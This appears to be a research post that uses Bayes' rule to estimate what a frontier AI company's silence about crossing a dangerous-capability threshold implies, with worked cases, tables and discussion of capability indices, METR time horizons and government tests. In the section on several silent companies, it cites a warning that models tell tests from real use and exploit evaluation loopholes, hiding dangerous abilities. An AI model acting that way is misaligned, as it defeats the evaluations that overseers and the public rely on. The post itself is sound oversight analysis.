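Laws and audits affect how likely a company is to notice that a model has crossed a threshold, and how likely it is to say so. An outsider who guesses those two probabilities, and two others, can calculate how much a missing declaration should change their belief.

Let p be the chance that a model has reached the threshold, judged before considering what the company has or hasn't said. Let q be the chance that the company detects a crossing, which includes finding enough evidence that it can't rule one out. Let d be the chance that it makes a declaration after detecting a crossing, and f the chance that it makes a precautionary declaration about a model that is below the threshold.

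A company whose model has crossed makes a declaration only if it both detects the crossing and speaks, which has a probability of qd. It makes no declaration with a probability of 1 − qd. A company whose model is below the threshold makes no declaration with a probability of 1 − f. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(crossed | no declaration) = p(1 − qd) / [p(1 − qd) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The likelihood ratio for silence is (1 − qd) / (1 − f). Silence is reassuring whenever qd, the chance that a company declares a real crossing, is larger than f, the chance that it raises a false alarm.

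### Three cases

The inputs below are illustrative. In each case, the outsider starts with a 30% chance that the model has crossed.

The first example is a diligent company, with q at 0.8, d at 0.9 and f at 0.1. Out of 1,000 models from such companies, 300 have crossed the threshold. The companies declare 216 of these and say nothing about the other 84. They also declare 70 of the 700 models below the threshold as a precaution, and say nothing about the other 630. So 84 of the 714 undeclared models have crossed, and the outsider's estimate falls from 30% to about 12%.

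A weak company might detect half of its crossings, declare 30% of those it detects, and never make a precautionary declaration about a safe model. If 300 of its 1,000 models had crossed the threshold, it would declare only 45 of them, leaving 255 crossings among the 955 undeclared models. Its silence about a model would therefore lower the estimated probability of a crossing only from 30% to 27%.

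The third case is full silence in an industry where all-clears are normal. Suppose 40% of companies above the threshold give neither a declaration nor an all-clear, but only 10% of those below it do. That makes 120 silent companies above the threshold and 70 below, so the estimate rises to 63%. (In the two-outcome version of Dye's model, the first figure was 100%.)

The table applies the same three likelihood ratios to other starting points.

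| Chance of a crossing beforehand | Diligent company, no declaration | Weak company, no declaration | Full silence where all-clears are normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 9% | 31% |
| 30% | 12% | 27% | 63% |
| 50% | 24% | 46% | 80% |
| 70% | 42% | 66% | 90% |
| 90% | 74% | 88% | 97% |

If an outsider initially thinks the probability that a diligent company has crossed a threshold is above 76%, a crossing remains more likely than not even when the company does not declare one. For a weak company, the initial probability only has to be above 54%.

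### What supports the inputs?

Nobody has measured q for AI companies. OpenAI underestimated the model that attacked Hugging Face even while testing that model's hacking ability, which is a reason to doubt values of q near 1. Outside experts also have trouble measuring models' abilities. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities without harder ones.

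The accounting studies give a rough range for qd. Companies reported 94% of their covenant breaches, and about a third of their weak financial controls before a restatement revealed them. The diligent company's 0.72 lies between these figures. The weak company's 0.15 is lower than both, but it may be realistic for a biological threshold, where tests are expensive and a declaration brings little prestige. The 40% estimated for cyberattacks measures investors' suspicion, so it can't serve as any of the four inputs.

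There is even less evidence about f. Several companies made precautionary declarations about biological weapons in 2025, so f was probably above zero for that danger, but nobody has established how many of the models involved were below the threshold.

The next table keeps p at 0.3 and f at 0.1, and varies how often companies detect crossings and declare them.

| | Declares 30% of the crossings it detects | Declares 60% | Declares 90% |
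|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 50% of crossings | 29% | 25% | 21% |
| Detects 80% | 27% | 20% | 12% |
| Detects 95% | 25% | 17% | 6% |

Only two of the nine estimates are below 15%, half of the original 30%. Even a company that declares every crossing it detects can't make up for weak tests. If its tests detect 80% of crossings, the estimate still can't fall below about 9%.

Changing f has less effect. Increasing it from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the diligent company's result from 12% to 15%, because a safe model is then less likely to go without a declaration. But a company that makes more precautionary declarations will probably also catch more real crossings. If q rises to 0.95 at the same time, the result is 8%, so a more cautious rule makes silence more reassuring overall.

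### Where should the starting estimate come from?

The choice of p usually affects the final answer more than anything the company says or doesn't say. For a diligent company, raising p from 10% to 70% raises the final answer from 3% to 42%. An outsider should therefore spend more effort on independently measuring what models can do than on interpreting silence.

#### Comparing models on an index

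One way to set p is to compare a model with others whose developers have already given a verdict. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162.

OpenAI declared that Astra met its Critical threshold for cyberattack and that GPT-5.6 Sol did not. Claude Fable 5.1 is halfway between them, so an outsider with no other information might give it about a 50% chance of meeting OpenAI's threshold. Anthropic's framework has no cyber threshold, so the company's silence about crossing one should not change that estimate. The same silence from a diligent company that did have such a threshold would lower the estimate to 24%.

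The 50% is rough, because the index doesn't measure hacking directly. On software engineering alone, Claude Fable 5.1 moves ahead of Astra, 167 to 164. Someone who thinks hacking depends mostly on software skill should start above 50%. By November, both companies had newer models at the top of the index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. An outsider should start higher for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1.

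For some thresholds, though, a record score may be only weak evidence that a model has crossed them. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. This result is a reason for a low p on whether a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, but it is much less relevant to the cyber threshold.

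#### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the other widely used measure. It is the length of task that METR predicts a model will complete successfully half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the measure provides little evidence about biological weapons.

METR's current tasks can no longer reliably measure the best models. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and in mid-2026 it gave no figure there for several recent models, including GPT-5.5. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

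Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, shows how quickly an estimate based on this measure can go out of date. In January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra's central forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The new model could therefore have barely improved on the previous best or already been far beyond the December forecast.

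The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A capability threshold is a level, so the error in the level is the one that affects p. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 moves the expected crossing date by almost five months.

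Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The problem is mostly between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, so it distorts comparisons with early models more than comparisons among current ones.

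Naam (2026) makes a more sweeping objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares horizons inferred from test scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on real work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if horizons double every four months, so a forecaster who trusted the tests could expect full automation of research far too early.

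This argument is stronger against some thresholds than others. Models could be poor at long, messy projects and still double the pace of research by doing many short tasks quickly. An outsider persuaded by Naam should therefore lower p more for models replacing researchers than for models doubling the pace of research.

#### Government tests

A test of the dangerous capability itself is better evidence than a general index. Suppose 90% of models that meet a cyber threshold would pass a government institute's test, compared with 30% of models that don't. If the initial estimate that a model meets the threshold is 30%, a pass raises it to 56% and a failure lowers it to 6%. If the model passes but a diligent company then makes no declaration, the estimate falls to 29%, close to the initial 30%.

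The result depends on how many models below the threshold would also pass the test. A model that can break into a simulated network with no active defenders, like the UK AI Security Institute's, may still fail against a well-protected system. If 60% of models below the threshold would pass such a test, a pass raises the estimate only to 39%.

#### Counting the same evidence twice

An outsider has to set p without using the company's silence, which can be hard because outside evaluators often rely on the company for information. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used mainly information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a member of staff. The assessment is useful, but if Anthropic had missed something, METR could easily have missed it too. An outsider who lowers p because of METR's findings, and then lowers it again because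 Anthropic made no declaration, partly counts the same evidence twice.

The evaluator may also have been testing something other than whether the model crossed a threshold. METR (2026) stated that its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold.

When an evaluator has had deep access, its findings can reasonably outweigh what the company has or hasn't declared. After METR's November report on Anthropic, Davidson (*Updates from METR report*, 2026) thought it much more likely that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that an intelligence explosion would follow, in which progress keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence. The same evidence supported the first claim much better than the second, so an outsider needs a separate p for each threshold.

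### How fast does the reassurance fade?

The formula applies to the time of the company's last assessment. A released model changes little afterwards, although users may find better ways to bring out its abilities. But companies keep developing better models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the top score on its index had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before.

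Suppose a diligent company's silence has lowered an outsider's estimate of the chance that it has crossed the threshold from 30% to 12%, and that a company still below the threshold has a 5% chance of crossing it each month. With no further news, the estimate passes 30% again in the fifth month and reaches 35% after six months. Without the original silence, it would be 49% by then. If faster progress raises the monthly chance to 10%, the estimate passes 30% after little more than two months.

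Publication delays use up much of that time. METR (2026) recorded its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September but published them on 9 November, 47 days later. By then it had finished a fuller assessment of Anthropic and referred readers to it.

This fading is separate from the suspicion that grows when a company should have finished its tests but still hasn't published the results. Both raise the estimate as the silence continues.

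### Models and thresholds that the formula misses

The formula covers one model at a time. Suppose the outsider also thinks that, if the released model is below the threshold, there is a 20% chance that the company has an internal model above it. Before the outsider considers the company's silence, the chance that the company has at least one model above the threshold is 44%. A diligent company's silence about the released model lowers this to 29%, not to the 12% that applies to the released model alone.

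Revising the threshold has a similar effect. If an outsider still cares about the old definition, and half of the models that met it don't meet the new one, an honest company will declare only half as many of the crossings the outsider cares about. In the diligent case, d falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and the estimate after silence is 23%.

The formula also treats every crossing as equally easy to detect. Suppose the threshold is a doubling in the pace of research, and the errors in a company's estimates of that multiple are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the true pace is 3 times the original, the company will almost certainly get an estimate above 2. If it is 2.1 times, the chance is only 60%, and at 1.9 times, the company has a 40% chance of wrongly finding a crossing.

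Suppose the company declares 90% of the crossings it finds, whether real or mistaken. If an outsider believes the true figure is either 1 or 3, with a 30% chance that it is 3, silence lowers that chance to about 4%. If the possible figures are instead 1.9 and 2.1, silence lowers the chance of a crossing only from 30% to 24%. Silence is therefore much more useful for ruling out a large acceleration than for settling a close case like Anthropic's in August.

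### When several companies are silent

Suppose four diligent companies have equally capable models, so that either all four have crossed a threshold or none has. None of them declares a crossing. If their chances of detecting a crossing were independent, the outsider could apply the likelihood ratio four times, and the estimate would fall from 30% to 0.4%.

But the companies' tests may all fail for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. If models from all four companies do this, all four companies may be falsely reassured.

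The next table keeps each company's overall chance of detecting a crossing at 80% but varies how much of the remaining 20% comes from a blind spot all four share.

| Chance of a shared blind spot | Chance of a crossing after one company's silence | After four companies' silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 12% | 6% |
| 20% | 12% | 12% |

In the bottom row, either all the companies miss a crossing or none do, so an outsider learns almost nothing more from the silence of three more companies than from the silence of the first. A similar problem arises if the companies share a reason to keep quiet, such as fear of the same government, because then d fails for all of them at once.

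A different kind of test would help more than another silent company. If an independent tester could find half of the crossings that the shared blind spot hides, and found no crossings, the estimate in the bottom row would fall from 12% to 6%.

That works only if the tester would have published a bad result. In METR's early 2026 pilot, a company could withdraw without announcement at any point before it approved the release of its private information. METR also says it had a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. If a company is missing from a report produced on those terms, an outsider can't tell whether it refused to take part, withdrew after a worrying result or was never asked.
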